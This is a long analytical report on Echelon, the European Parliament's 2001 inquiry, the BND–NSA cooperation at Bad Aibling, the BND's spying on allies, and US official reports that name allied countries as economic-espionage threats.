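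Using NSA intelligence to fight bribery is one-sided, because American law restricts the agency's spying on American companies and most of the corruption it finds will therefore be foreign. The wiretap of Raytheon's representative in Brazil was made by the Brazilian police. In Indonesia, President Suharto's daughter received a free stake worth $15 million in an American-backed power project. Campbell thought evidence of bribery should go to the police, and knew of no case in which the United States had handed it over. A prosecution would have tested the evidence in court, but it might also have exposed how the NSA obtained it.

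## Echelon and the European Parliament's inquiry

The United States and its Five Eyes partners used a system called Echelon to intercept private and business messages carried by satellite. In July 2000 the European Parliament created a committee to find out whether Echelon existed and whether it threatened European companies. The committee could not force anyone to testify or hand over files, and Britain was the only Five Eyes country in the European Union. The committee still showed that the system existed, mostly from published documents and the size of antennas, but it could not show that anyone had used the system to help an American company.

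### How Echelon worked

From the 1960s, Intelsat satellites carried telephone calls between continents. The widest beam of such a satellite covers about a third of the earth, and anyone underneath with a large enough antenna can receive it. No single site can receive every satellite, so a listener who wants them all needs stations in several parts of the world. According to *Report on the existence of a global system for the interception* (Schmid, 2001), none of the five countries in the UKUSA agreement, a secret pact of the late 1940s, had territory in all the right places, so they could listen worldwide only as a group. Schmid, a German Social Democrat, drafted the report as the committee's rapporteur.

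Computers called Dictionaries searched the intercepted messages for particular words or addresses, and each country had its own list of search terms. Nicky Hager, a New Zealand journalist, told the committee that the stations also ran American lists and sent the results straight to the United States, so the British did not know what their own station at Morwenstow, in Cornwall, was collecting for the NSA. If that is right, a British minister could honestly deny knowing that the Americans were using British soil to spy on a French company. However, Hager's sources were in New Zealand, and *The ECHELON Affair* (Piodi and Mombelli, 2014), a history based on the Parliament's archives, points out that he reasoned about Europe by analogy with the South Pacific.

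The witnesses disagreed about what "Echelon" meant. Hager used it for the whole system, while the American researcher Jeffrey Richelson said it referred to a computer network for filtering data. In a declassified instruction from 1991, the US Navy ordered a unit at Sugar Grove, West Virginia, to "maintain and operate an ECHELON site" without explaining what that was. Schmid concluded that the system, or parts of it, had been called Echelon at least for some time.

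### From a book to an inquiry

Hager published the first detailed account of Echelon in 1996, after interviewing more than 50 people who had worked for New Zealand's signals intelligence agency or been otherwise involved in intelligence. The Parliament's technology assessment office then commissioned a study of surveillance, which appeared in January 1998. Steve Wright, who wrote it, gave Echelon only two pages but claimed that the NSA routinely intercepted all email, telephone and fax communications in Europe. The office did not submit its studies to scientific review.

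Duncan Campbell wrote a second study for the office in 1999. He described the technology in much more detail and accused the United States of using interception to win contracts from European companies, including Airbus and Thomson-CSF. This accusation attracted the most attention, although he had taken it from newspaper reports. In March 2000 the European Commission told the Parliament that it had received two letters of reassurance. The British wrote that their agencies worked within the law, and the State Department wrote that American intelligence took no requests from private firms. Most of the members who spoke were dissatisfied.

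The Greens collected 170 signatures for a formal committee of inquiry, 13 more than they needed. The larger parties preferred a temporary committee, which has weaker powers. They argued that a committee of inquiry could examine only breaches of Community law, could not investigate countries outside the EU, and could not summon officials if their government pleaded secrecy. Piodi and Mombelli suspect that the parties also wanted to avoid damaging relations with Britain. The legal argument was sound, and a formal inquiry would probably have learned little more. But it would have obliged the British and German governments to either answer or openly plead secrecy.

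### Witnesses and canceled meetings

The temporary committee had 36 members and a year to report. Its mandate was to verify that Echelon existed, assess whether such a system was compatible with European law, and find out whether interception put European industry at risk. It heard journalists, lawyers, encryption specialists, European commissioners and members of national parliaments. It listed only two witnesses as representatives of secret services, both of them German officials.

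The best-informed witnesses disagreed about economic espionage. Campbell produced documents showing that CIA officials took part in trade promotion meetings, and argued that the Advocacy Center used intelligence to help American bidders. Schmid accepted the documents but called it speculation that the Center owed its success to intercepted messages. The American journalist James Bamford said that in 20 years of research he had never found evidence that the NSA passed intelligence to American firms. Hager thought that economic interception concerned whole economies more than individual companies.

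When a delegation went to Washington in May 2001, the CIA, the NSA, the State Department and the Advocacy Center canceled their meetings with it at the last minute. The delegation did meet the chairman of the House intelligence committee and James Woolsey, who repeated his account of spying on bribery but gave no specific examples. Schmid wrote that he could only assume the Center was involved in something secret. He also noticed that its brochure mentioned 19 government agencies but listed only 18. The cancellations and the missing agency prove little, since officials may have many reasons to avoid a foreign parliament's inquiry and the brochure may contain a counting error.

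Desmond Perkins, the Commission's head of encryption, gave the most embarrassing testimony. He told the committee that the NSA usually checked the Commission's encryption systems, that he had relatives at the agency, and that the Americans "read everything". Perkins later explained that he had meant only that the Americans intercepted all sorts of traffic, not that they could decipher it. His superior said there had been no contacts between the Commission and the NSA.

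### What the antennas showed

Since the agencies would not say what their stations did, Schmid tried to infer it from what outsiders could see. He began with sites that had satellite dishes but were closed to visitors, because broadcasters and research institutes generally let people in. He then considered the size of the dishes. Dishes for spy satellites can be small, and most military dishes are small because armies have to move them. Receiving Intelsat's widest beam required a dish 25 to 30 meters across at first, and 15 to 20 meters later. He reasoned that a closed site with at least two dishes of 18 meters or more was certainly intercepting civilian communications, whatever else it did.

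The timing of the antennas' construction also matched Intelsat's expansion. Intelsat's satellites first covered the whole globe in the late 1960s, with beams over the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans. By about 1973, Yakima, in Washington State, had one large antenna pointing toward the Pacific, and Morwenstow had two for the Atlantic and Indian Oceans. Newer satellites added narrower beams that these two stations could not fully cover. Stations to intercept those beams opened at Sugar Grove and in Hong Kong in the late 1970s.

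This evidence is ingenious but uneven. Schmid had no measurements for the dishes at Yakima and relied on Hager's description of them as large. At many sites, white covers hid which way the antennas pointed. An antenna's size indicates only what a station can receive, not which messages the staff read or who gets the results.

Official documents did more to settle the matter. In 2000 the New Zealand government stated that its station at Waihopai intercepted communications satellites and named the five partner agencies. The same year, the British parliament's intelligence committee reported that when NSA equipment failed for about three days, GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had served the NSA's American customers directly. To do this at such short notice, the two agencies must have shared far more than occasional reports.

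### What the committee found

The committee adopted the report on July 3, 2001, by 27 votes to 5 with 2 abstentions. The report stated that the existence of a global interception system operated by the five countries was "no longer in doubt", and that the system's purpose was to intercept private and commercial communications, not military ones.

The inquiry also found that the system was "probably not nearly as extensive" as some of the media had assumed. Where traffic was heavy, satellites carried only a very small part of it. The five countries had access to few of the cables that carried most of the rest, and they employed too few analysts to read everything they collected. By then Campbell himself had abandoned the idea that surveillance was total.

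Schmid wrote that American intelligence services intercepted detailed communications between companies, particularly during the award of contracts, and justified this as a way to fight bribery. He saw a risk that they would use the information to help American competitors. But on the frequent claim that they had used the global system in this way, he concluded that "no such case has been substantiated". The Parliament's resolution repeats both statements. His report therefore neither proved that Echelon stole secrets for American companies nor cleared the United States. Piodi and Mombelli slightly overstate the report when they summarize it as finding that Echelon itself had intercepted European companies' communications, because the passage on contracts refers to American services in general.

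The resolution also cites an estimate by unnamed American sources that this surveillance could earn American industry up to $7 billion in contracts, but does not explain how they arrived at the number. The same sources reportedly said that 5 percent of secretly collected intelligence served economic purposes. Elsewhere in the report, Woolsey makes a different claim, that 5 percent of economic intelligence comes from stolen secrets, and someone may have confused the two.

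Schmid thought interception was poorly suited to stealing technology, since companies mostly keep their designs inside the firm, where an employee or a hacker can get them more easily. Interception works better when negotiators abroad have to consult their head office about an important bid, as with the Airbus and Thomson-CSF contracts.

He also doubted that the United States would take the political risk. Woolsey had told the delegation that Congress "would go mad" if an agency favored a particular firm, and Schmid agreed. This is a good reason to think that nobody routinely handed over transcripts, but a weaker reason to rule out the kind of quiet hint Loch Johnson described, to improve a bid, because that would be much harder to prove.

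The report rejects bribery as an excuse for interception because a 1997 international convention already required governments to prosecute it. But a ban does not by itself stop companies from paying bribes. A stronger objection is that Woolsey's contrast between honest Americans and corrupt Europeans does not fit a 1999 ranking of 19 exporting countries by their companies' willingness to bribe. Germany and the United States shared ninth place, while France and Italy did worse and Britain and Sweden did better.

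### The list of alleged commercial cases

The report includes a table of 28 entries on industrial espionage. Schmid presented them as published stories rather than findings, and warned that some sources described the same case in very different ways. Enercon, a German maker of wind turbines, appears five times. In some versions engineers from Kenetech, an American competitor, photographed its turbine. In others the NSA passed on the technical details. A selection shows how varied the entries are:

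| Target | Alleged spy | Allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Enercon | Kenetech, the NSA or both | Theft of a turbine design, which an American firm then patented |
| Volkswagen | NSA | Recording of a 1993 videoconference with José Ignacio López, a former General Motors manager, for General Motors |
| Siemens | DGSE or unknown | Theft of its price calculations for South Korea's high-speed trains; tapped lines in Seoul |
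| German economics ministry | CIA | Questioning of an official about exports to Iran |
| Thyssen | BP | Interception of faxes about a North Sea drilling contract |
| Los Alamos laboratory | Israel | Hacking by two employees of the Israeli nuclear program in 1988 |

Most of the sources are German newspapers, magazines and a popular book. Three entries come from Campbell, who took them from the North American press, so they do not independently confirm those reports. The economics ministry case has a better source than most, a publication by the domestic intelligence service of the German state of Baden-Württemberg, but it concerns trade with Iran, and no American company gained from it. In the Volkswagen case, General Motors had accused López of taking its secrets to Volkswagen, so if the NSA did record him, it was helping an American company protect its own secrets.

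The table is a useful record of what Europeans believed in 2001, but it is weak evidence and does not contradict the finding that nobody had substantiated a case.

### The dissenters

Four groups of members added minority opinions. Three left-wing members wrote that the report should have told Britain to leave Echelon and Germany to close the American listening post at Bad Aibling, which the BND later took over. They and two Greens, Patricia McKenna and Ilka Schröder, complained that the majority cared more about companies' secrets than about citizens' privacy. The Greens also thought it hypocritical to criticize Echelon while planning a European secret service, and wanted to abolish secret services. Jean-Charles Marchiani, a French member, accused Britain and other member states of putting the English-speaking world before Europe, and called for sanctions or at least preventive measures.

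Maurizio Turco, an Italian member, made the most awkward charge, that Europe had ignored its own services. He wrote that Germany and the Netherlands were certainly using similar technology, and France probably was, so some member states must be intercepting the communications of other members' citizens and businesses. This was a little unfair to Schmid, who had named France as the only EU country able to run a global system alone and had asked member states not to spy on one another's industry. But Turco was right that Europe's own services had received too little attention. According to the Austrian press reports of 2018, the BND was targeting ministries and companies in Austria throughout the inquiry.

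### What became of the recommendations

The Parliament adopted the resolution on September 5, 2001, with 367 votes in favor and 34 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Echelon interception system* (2001), an entry in its file on the procedure, gives 154 votes against, while Piodi and Mombelli, in another of the Parliament's publications, give 159. Neither publication explains the difference, which could not have changed the result.

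Much of the resolution is about self-defense. It urges European institutions to encrypt their email routinely, and governments to support encryption software whose code anyone can inspect for hidden weaknesses. It also asks member states to give all Europeans the same level of legal protection against interception, and to agree on a treaty clause banning industrial espionage against one another. It calls on Britain and Germany to let American services intercept communications from their territory only if they comply with the European Convention on Human Rights. The committee had also wanted Britain to explain its role in the alliance and in any industrial espionage, but the resolution omits this request. Piodi and Mombelli see the omission as a sign of how anxious the Parliament was not to embarrass Britain.

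Six days after the vote, the attacks of September 11 changed the politics of surveillance. When the Council, which represents the member governments, and the Commission reported on their progress in October 2002, they talked mainly about network security and a new privacy directive. One member objected that the statements had nothing to do with the subject. McKenna pointed out that the directive even let governments have communications data stored for a time. In another resolution on November 7, the Parliament regretted that the two institutions had failed to react adequately and repeated its main demands.

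The Parliament wanted the EU treaties to include a clause against industrial espionage, but they still have none. It also wanted an agreement under which Europe and the United States would give each other's citizens and companies the same protection as their own. President Biden's 2022 order on signals intelligence partly meets that second demand, but only for individuals.

### What later leaks confirmed

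NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden support the finding that Echelon existed. They use the name for a program that collected messages from Intelsat satellites, which fits Schmid's conclusion that the name may have covered only parts of the system.

Schmid's view that the five countries had little access to cables now looks less reassuring, given DR's report that Denmark let the NSA search its cable taps. The committee had some warning of this, since two Danish journalists testified in January 2001 that Denmark had cooperated with the United States since 1984 and had greatly expanded its interception in the 1990s. Schmid may have been right about the cables the five could reach by themselves, but he gave too little weight to the access other allies could offer.

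The most important later document on commercial espionage is the NSA's 2002 order on French export bids, issued within about a year of the resolution. It shows that the agency's interest went well beyond the general economic trends Hager had described. But the committee found no proven case of commercial espionage, and no later leak has provided one.

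## Germany's foreign intelligence service and its European partners

Between 2005 and 2013, the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, ran thousands of American searches for the messages of other European governments, although its agreement with the NSA put most European targets off limits. Cooperation between two allies can therefore become a way to spy on a third. In the same years, the BND also spied on many of Germany's partners for its own purposes. Most of its known targets were political. Some were companies, but nobody has shown that either agency stole their secrets to help a competitor.

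### How the Bad Aibling arrangement worked

The US Army opened a listening station at Bad Aibling, in Bavaria, in 1952, and the site later became part of the Echelon network. When the Americans decided to leave, the BND and its American counterpart agreed to keep using it together. They signed a memorandum on April 28, 2002. The BND took over the antennas in April 2004 and, in return, had to share what it collected.

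Most of what outsiders know about the memorandum comes from Kurt Graulich, a former federal judge who examined the arrangement for a parliamentary inquiry. The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, holds the public version of his 2015 report. The memorandum bound both agencies to German and American law, and neither could use the other for spying that its own law forbade. For most European countries, it allowed collection only on certain subjects, which according to Electrospaces included terrorism, organized crime and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. BND staff recalled that the Americans themselves had proposed the European limit, which makes it unlikely that the NSA misunderstood it.

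According to *Zur Bedeutung des nationalen Schutzregimes für transnationale Kooperationen des BND*, an article from the German civil liberties group Humanistische Union, each side also promised to respect the other's national interests. However, Graulich did not find the phrase "German interests" in the agreement's main text or first annex.

The system worked as follows:

1. The NSA put its selectors on a server, and BND staff at Bad Aibling fetched them several times a day.
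2. Once a week, the BND ran the new selectors through a filter called DAFIS, which approved or rejected each one.
3. The station's computers searched satellite traffic for the approved selectors.
4. DAFIS then checked the intercepted messages, because a permitted target might be talking to a German.
5. The system sent the remaining messages to the NSA automatically, and the BND normally kept no lasting copy.

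By 2013 the NSA had supplied about 690,000 phone numbers and 7.8 million internet selectors, according to figures from the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung that Electrospaces cites.

Until June 2008, BND staff checked the selectors by hand, looking mainly for German country codes and company names. DAFIS then took over, checking them in three stages. The first caught obvious signs of a German user, such as the telephone code 49 or an email address ending in ".de". The second compared selectors with a list of foreign numbers and addresses that the BND knew Germans were using. The third looked for conflicts with "German interests", which the BND had never defined. Before the Snowden leaks, the third stage had no more than 500 search terms. The BND added European governments to it only after finding them among the NSA's targets.

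The BND originally built the DAFIS filter for its own interceptions, to comply with the German constitution's protection of private communications. In the BND's view, this protection covered Germans everywhere and anybody in Germany, but not foreigners abroad. The filter could also miss Germans. BND employees admitted during the parliamentary hearings that its first two stages would have let through the email address of Günther Oettinger, a German member of the European Commission, which ended in "ec.europa.eu". The third stage probably would have too, they said.

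The BND also could not judge most American requests on their merits. NSA analysts attached a reason to each internet selector, but BND staff could not read it because the two agencies used different database systems. Some BND staff also did not know the text of the memorandum.

### What the rejected selectors show

The German government refused to let the inquiry committee see the selectors, so Graulich read them on the committee's behalf. He worked in a BND building in Berlin for nearly four months, with a BND lawyer and a BND engineer available to help. The opposition wanted to see the lists itself, but the Federal Constitutional Court sided with the government in 2016. *Selektoren-Urteil des BVerfG* (von Achenbach and Nešković, 2016) accused the court of diminishing parliament. Outsiders therefore depend on one investigator's account of evidence they cannot see, although his findings were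 critical of both the BND and the NSA.

The main list contained 39,082 selectors that the BND had rejected between 2005 and March 2015. This was less than 1 percent of everything the NSA had supplied, and it says nothing about the selectors that the BND accepted. Graulich sorted the list by target, and these were some of the groups:

| Target | Internet identifiers | Internet selectors | Phone selectors |
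|---|---|---|---|
| Governments of EU countries | 2,195 | 22,024 | 206 |
| EU institutions | 116 | 887 | 5 |
| Other people and companies in EU countries | 29 | 321 | 119 |
| Germans and German companies outside the EU | 355 | 3,269 | 354 |

An identifier is a single address or account, while a selector is one way of writing it in computer code. Graulich gives the example of max.mustermann@internet.org. In a web link, the "@" can appear as "%40" and the dot as "%2E", and other systems write them differently. The search system needs a separate selector for each version, and one email address can have up to about 20. The NSA's 22,024 government selectors covered 2,195 identifiers, an average of ten selectors each. These identifiers included the addresses of the entire staffs of some government offices.

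The word "rejected" is misleading, because the BND turned down many of these selectors only after using them for months or years. Electrospaces' *New details about the selectors NSA provided to BND* (2015) reports that 12 percent of the European government selectors had been active for up to 100 days and 87 percent for longer. These percentages are hard to reconcile with Graulich's statement that most of the selectors he examined had never been active, since government selectors made up more than half of the list. They are consistent with his finding that the BND rejected most of the EU-related selectors only from August 2013 onward, after the Snowden leaks had begun. At least 401 identifiers belonging to Germans had also been active for a time.

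Even so, the searches may have caught little. Bad Aibling intercepted satellite links from crisis regions such as Afghanistan, the Middle East and Africa, while traffic within Europe travelled by cable. The station would miss a call between officials in Paris and Brussels, but it might pick up one from Paris to Kabul. Electrospaces suggests that the NSA may have wanted such calls, which would mean it was less interested in Europe than in what European officials knew about the crisis regions. The BND told Graulich that it usually could not establish whether a selector had caught anything.

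Graulich still found that the NSA had seriously breached the memorandum. A few individual European targets might have been legitimate, but he saw no justification for covering whole offices. The NSA had also used a joint project as cover for spying on EU countries, which could have damaged Germany's relations with them. The NSA did not take up his offer to talk. DW quotes his conclusion that the cooperation was "neither transparent nor steerable for the German side". He recommended that agencies start such projects only when both can read the reasons for every selector.

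### EADS, Eurocopter and the question of economic espionage

The clearest commercial targets were on a separate list of 74 phone numbers outside Germany. Fifty-two belonged to EADS, the European aerospace group now called Airbus, and 22 to its helicopter subsidiary, Eurocopter. BND staff noticed them in late 2005 because phone selectors, unlike internet selectors, came with American comments that the staff could read. They deactivated these selectors in January 2006. Forty-seven of them also appear among the 39,082 rejected selectors, probably because the NSA resubmitted them later.

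Graulich suspected economic espionage but found no proof of it in these numbers or in the selectors for German companies. He explained that the same information can have commercial and military value. For example, a firm that builds tunnels or reinforced structures may work for a city or an army. An investigator also cannot tell from a phone number alone why someone wants to monitor it.

This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't rule out a commercial motive on the NSA's part. The BND had no files from which Graulich could reconstruct how its staff had handled the EADS numbers, and the NSA gave no explanation. EADS made weapons as well as airliners, so the Americans may have had a security reason. A commercial interest is also plausible, because the NSA's 2002 order on the French economy called for details of large export bids, and EADS was partly French and regularly competed for such contracts.

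The NSA appears from the table to have cared much more about governments than about companies, but the list probably exaggerates the difference. In August 2013, BND employees searched the database specifically for European government addresses and rejected them in bulk, which made governments more likely to end up on the list.

### What the BND collected for itself

The BND had its own selectors for EU and NATO countries. According to Electrospaces, it found about 2,800 of them in November 2013 and deleted them, but this remained secret for almost two years. The Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium, a parliamentary oversight panel, then investigated. Its *Öffentliche Bewertung des Parlamentarischen Kontrollgremiums* (2016) describes a list that had about 3,300 targets with around 15,000 identifiers in October 2015. The BND had blocked these entries but kept them in its database, and it had already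 reactivated some others. The two counts may differ because the list grew after 2013.

More than two-thirds of the targets were diplomatic missions. The list also included dozens of ministries and a smaller number of presidents, prime ministers and ministers, or their staffs. Press reports summarized by Electrospaces named the French foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, and the interior ministries of Poland, Austria, Denmark and Croatia.

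In nearly all the sensitive cases, the BND hoped to learn about a third country. It targeted the office of one partner's head of state or government after a phone call about a kidnapping, but learned nothing useful. It monitored many addresses at a ministry for years, partly because of weapons shipments through the ministry's country, but only one address produced useful reports. More than half of its reports from an EU institution were based on daily news summaries, which it could probably have obtained openly.

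The panel thought about a third of the 3,300 targets were very probably lawful, many because they belonged to crisis countries. News stories that called all the targets illegal therefore exaggerated. But the panel considered spying on partners' leaders disproportionate, and it found no sign that the BND had regularly weighed the likely intelligence against the political risk.

Roughly 50 of the targets were organizations and companies, in fields such as aerospace, arms, transport, media and consulting. In one case, involving a company the panel did not name, the BND had picked up signs of international deals with a country that interested the German government. The panel accepted that monitoring the company produced information useful for security, but questioned whether the BND had needed to target that particular company. The published examples include no case in which the BND passed a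 company's secrets to a German competitor.

The BND collected economic intelligence in the broader sense. Its selectors carried topic codes, which Der Spiegel reported included arms production, terrorist financing and agricultural policy. The code for agricultural policy suggests that the BND sometimes looked for information useful to policymakers, although it does not prove that the target was an ally. Other codes marked results to be withheld from particular foreign partners, including the United States and Denmark, with which the BND shared other intelligence.

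The panel also criticized the government for keeping quiet for so long. The BND's president, Gerhard Schindler, told the chancellor's office about the problem in late October 2013, around the time that Angela Merkel publicly objected to American surveillance of her phone. The government did not give the panel a proper account until October 2015, which the panel called a breach of its legal duty. Schindler told the parliamentary inquiry that spying on European countries was not illegal. This was arguable under the law as the BND then read it, since German law set hardly any limits on spying abroad and the government's instructions to the BND did not exclude allies.

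### Targets in Austria and the United States

Two leaked lists show more of the BND's commercial targets. One, which led Austria to protest in 2018, contained nearly 2,000 connections at ministries, banks and most major companies. Austria is neutral and outside NATO, but it shares EU membership, a border and police cooperation with Germany.

Monitoring a bank's phone lines can help an intelligence service trace payments for weapons or terrorism, and monitoring a manufacturer's can reveal exports to a country under sanctions. Either can also reveal a competitor's plans. The list does not show which of this information the BND wanted, and no Austrian company is known to have lost a contract because of the surveillance. But the list covers so many companies that suspicion of a few illegal deals is unlikely to explain all of it.

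It is also unclear when the spying stopped. The list ends in 2006, but that may only be where the leaked file ends. The 2015 press reports had already named Austria's interior ministry and diplomatic missions among the BND's more recent targets.

The American list is about twice as long. Der Spiegel reported in 2017 that the BND had used about 4,000 selectors for American targets between 1998 and 2006. They included the White House, government departments and companies such as Lockheed Martin, which was also among the targets reported in 2015. An intelligence service can have military reasons to target a defense manufacturer, and neither report describes what the BND learned.

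The best-known cases of BND spying on Americans are purely political. The BND listened to American secretaries of state and defense, and to senators, when they used insecure phone lines while traveling. In January 2026, Die Zeit reported that the BND had also intercepted President Obama's calls. If the report is right, it did so during the same period that Chancellor Merkel objected to American surveillance of her calls.

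### How German law changed

In 2016 the Bundestag passed a law on the BND's interception of foreigners' communications abroad. It banned interception to gain competitive advantages, which the law called economic espionage. Like the American rule, the ban depends on purpose, so the BND could still monitor a foreign company for security reasons.

The law also restricted searches aimed at EU institutions, member states' public bodies and EU citizens. The BND could still target them to detect serious threats, or to gather information about events outside the EU that were especially relevant to Germany's security. This second exception resembles the reason the BND had given for most of its sensitive targets, so the law probably allowed some of the old practice to continue under closer supervision. These restrictions did not protect the United States.

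Journalists and the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders challenged the law, and on May 19, 2020, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled it unconstitutional. The court held that the German state must respect the privacy of communications even when it spies on foreigners abroad. It allowed such spying but demanded clearer limits and independent oversight with court-like powers. When the BND uses a partner's selectors, it must also check the selectors and the results. That requirement addresses the main weakness at Bad Aibling, where the BND could not read the NSA's reasons for its selectors.

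The Bundestag amended the law in 2021 and created an Independent Control Council to approve and review the BND's interception. The government now wants to replace the law. On August 12, 2026, the cabinet approved a bill that would give the BND broader powers, partly to make Germany less reliant on tips from its allies, according to the Associated Press (2026). That reliance is also a reason a service might accept selectors it cannot check.

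The bill would let the BND take "active measures" as well as collect information. According to Großwald's *Berlin's Cabinet Adopts the Intelligence Reform Giving BND and BfV Active Measures*, the agency could disable the computers of state-backed hackers or sabotage weapons facilities under defined threat conditions, if the Control Council approved. Critics quoted in DW's *Unconstitutional?* (2026) say this crosses red lines. In *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf des Gesetzes zur Reform der Nachrichtendienste*, a legal opinion for a civil liberties group, Schantz (2026) complained that the government had allowed too little time to comment on the 707-page draft. Newsday noted that the reform still needed parliament's approval after the cabinet's decision.

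## American official reports that name allies as a threat

American officials have warned about spying by allies since the early 1990s, but they have rarely named those allies in public. The main exception came in 1996, when the CIA told the Senate that France and Israel were among about half a dozen governments extensively engaged in economic espionage. Other reports identified allies only by letters, or with phrases such as "allies and partners". The warnings are good evidence that some allies were trying to get American technology, but much weaker evidence of how often those allies succeeded or which of them did it most.

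### The GAO report on foreign-owned contractors

GAO's *Defense Industrial Security* (1996) contains the most quoted warning, that a country identified only as Country A ran the "most aggressive" spying operation of any American ally. Cooper repeated the warning in his Senate statement eight days later.

The GAO report was mainly about American defense contractors with foreign owners. There were 54 of them, with 657 classified contracts worth $5.4 billion. The Pentagon required these companies to have approved American citizens on their boards as trustees, to keep secrets from the owners. GAO examined 14 companies and found that most of the trustees did little more than attend quarterly meetings. Several companies received hundreds of visits from their owners' staff. The companies' work included flight controls for the B-2 bomber and heat shields for Trident missiles.

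GAO took its account of allied spying from intelligence agencies' reports and briefings in 1993 and from a classified interagency report of 1994. It did not try to find out whether any secrets had leaked. The judgment about Country A came from a single unnamed agency, and GAO did not test it. Half of the 14 companies in GAO's sample were British-owned and none had an Israeli owner, so if Country A is Israel, as seems almost certain, the sample could not have tested that judgment.

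The interagency report also defined economic espionage to include the theft of classified government data. GAO's first example for Country A is very probably the Pollard case, which involved little American technology. "Most aggressive" therefore refers to spying in general, and an ally could fit that description without stealing much from companies.

Cooper said that GAO had discussed "the espionage activities of five allies", but the evidence against the other countries varied:

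- Country B, which is probably France, recruited agents inside American companies.
- Country C's intelligence service helped a company obtain technology when it wanted to work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defense program.
- Country D had no official foreign intelligence service. Its companies collected information for themselves, and its government obtained much of it.
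- Country E's intelligence service had not targeted the United States at all, as far as officials knew. They worried that its companies would let American technology leak to other countries.

Later writers have made the warning sound firmer than it was. Clarke attributes the statement about the most aggressive ally to GAO and inserts Israel's name, but GAO named no country and was reporting another agency's opinion.

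### The CIA's answer to the Senate

The CIA's accusation is more useful because the agency named countries and defined its terms. After a hearing in February 1996, senators asked the CIA in writing how it distinguished economic espionage from aggressive but legitimate research. Its unclassified answers, sent on May 10, appear in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Current and Projected National Security Threats to the United States* (1996).

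The agency counted only secret efforts that a government directed or orchestrated to collect American economic secrets or companies' confidential information. It identified "about a half dozen governments" that did this extensively, including France, Israel, China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. According to the text the Senate Intelligence Committee printed, the agency thought Japan's efforts were mostly legal and consisted of seeking publicly available material or hiring well-placed consultants. GAO gave a harsher account of Country D, rumored to be Japan, whose employees had been "quite successful" in exploiting Americans with access to secrets.

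The CIA could have kept the names secret, as it did its entire answers to six other questions. Its willingness to embarrass two partners in public suggests it was confident in naming them. But it gave no cases or dates, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was describing current operations or ones from the 1980s.

Gadi Baltiansky, an Israeli embassy spokesman, told reporters that Israel was "not involved in any sort of espionage" against the United States and called the accusation "a recycling of a very old story". According to J. Weekly, a Jewish newspaper in California, the CIA had never before named these countries on the public record.

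Senator Arlen Specter gave much larger numbers at the Senate's February 28 hearing on economic espionage that year. He said that experts knew of 51 countries with spies in the United States who looked for economic intelligence, among other things, and that FBI investigations involved 23 countries. The three figures are compatible because they count different things. A country with one officer who asked about trade policy could be among the 51 even if the FBI wasn't investigating it and the CIA didn't consider its efforts extensive.

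### A withdrawn profile of Israel

Official reports may contain little original evidence. The Pentagon's 1995 profile of Israel, which the department withdrew after complaints about its remarks on ethnic ties, drew on newspapers, a defense magazine and books, including one by Jeffrey Richelson. A reader who had seen the same stories in the press could easily have mistaken the profile for independent confirmation.

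Some of the profile may still be true. According to the profile, a contractor lost a piece of radar test equipment during a visit by Israelis in the mid-1980s, and two years later Israel asked the company to repair the missing item. But the profile doesn't name the company or give a source for this story.

An introduction to the profile contained a warning that many of America's military "friends" were economic threats, and it listed France, Italy, Israel, Japan, Germany and Britain. The Pentagon told Specter that a defense contractor, not the department, had written it. The Pentagon also acknowledged that many contractors felt they were getting too little useful information about threats, and suggested that this might have led someone to prepare the profile.

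### From France and Israel to China and Russia

Even in the 1990s, most of the public documents left out the allies' names. The later shift to naming adversaries was therefore less dramatic in these documents than accounts of them often suggest.

| Date | Document | Adversaries named | Treatment of allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | First annual report to Congress | None in the public version | Names only in the classified version |
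| February 1996 | GAO report | None | Five allies, identified by letter |
| May 1996 | CIA's answer to the Senate | China, Russia, Iran, Cuba | France and Israel named |
| 2011 | Counterintelligence report on cyberspace | Mainly China and Russia | Unnamed "allies and partners" |
| 2018 | Counterintelligence report on cyberspace | China, Russia, Iran | Unnamed countries with closer ties to the United States |

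The larger change was that officials named adversaries more openly. The 2008 edition of the report to Congress mentioned China only a few times in its main text, for example as a source of many visitors to Energy Department sites. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on 2011 ONCIX Report* (2011), a computer security blog post, points out that the next edition named China and Russia from the start.

The Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive (2011), which coordinated American counterintelligence, published that edition. The report called Chinese actors the world's "most active and persistent perpetrators of economic espionage", although the intelligence agencies could not confirm who was behind many of the intrusions from China. The section on American partners is two sentences long. According to the summary, some allies and partners used their broad access to American institutions to acquire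 sensitive information, mostly by drawing it out of people in conversation and through other human sources.

Joel Brenner, who had run the office until 2009, was more specific. He told The Washington Times (2011) that "the French and the Israelis are among those" allies. His remark is useful because he had read the secret reports, but he was describing past spying by the two countries and gave no example.

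The 2018 report added Iran to the leading threats and again noted that friendlier countries had used cyber espionage to obtain American technology. Intelligence agencies' broader threat assessments have also focused on North Korea.

### Why the allies' names disappeared

The threat from China grew, or at least became easier to see. Six of the seven Economic Espionage Act cases decided in fiscal year 2010 had a link to China. Computers had also made large thefts much easier. Investigators found 250,000 pages of sensitive documents in the home of Dongfan Chung, a former Boeing engineer convicted of economic espionage for China's aviation industry. The paper would have filled nearly four filing cabinets, but the Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive calculated that the same text would fit on one CD.

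This explains why China got more space, but not why the reports stopped naming France and Israel. China, Russia and Iran were already on the CIA's list in 1996, and the 2011 report still described economic espionage by allies in the present tense.

Diplomacy better explains the missing names. The 1995 report had given foreign relations as a reason for keeping the list of countries secret. By 2011 the United States also wanted allies' help against China, and accusing France of theft in that year's report would not have helped to secure it. An annex to the report presents Germany, South Korea, Japan, France and Britain as fellow victims of Chinese or Russian spying. Mike Rogers, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, responded to the report by urging allies in Europe and Asia to "join forces to pressure Beijing".

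The office did not name the allies it suspected, but the annex repeats press reports of allies' suspicions about one another and the United States. According to these reports, Germans considered France and the United States the main culprits among friendly countries, and French domestic intelligence had called China and the United States the leading hackers of French businesses.

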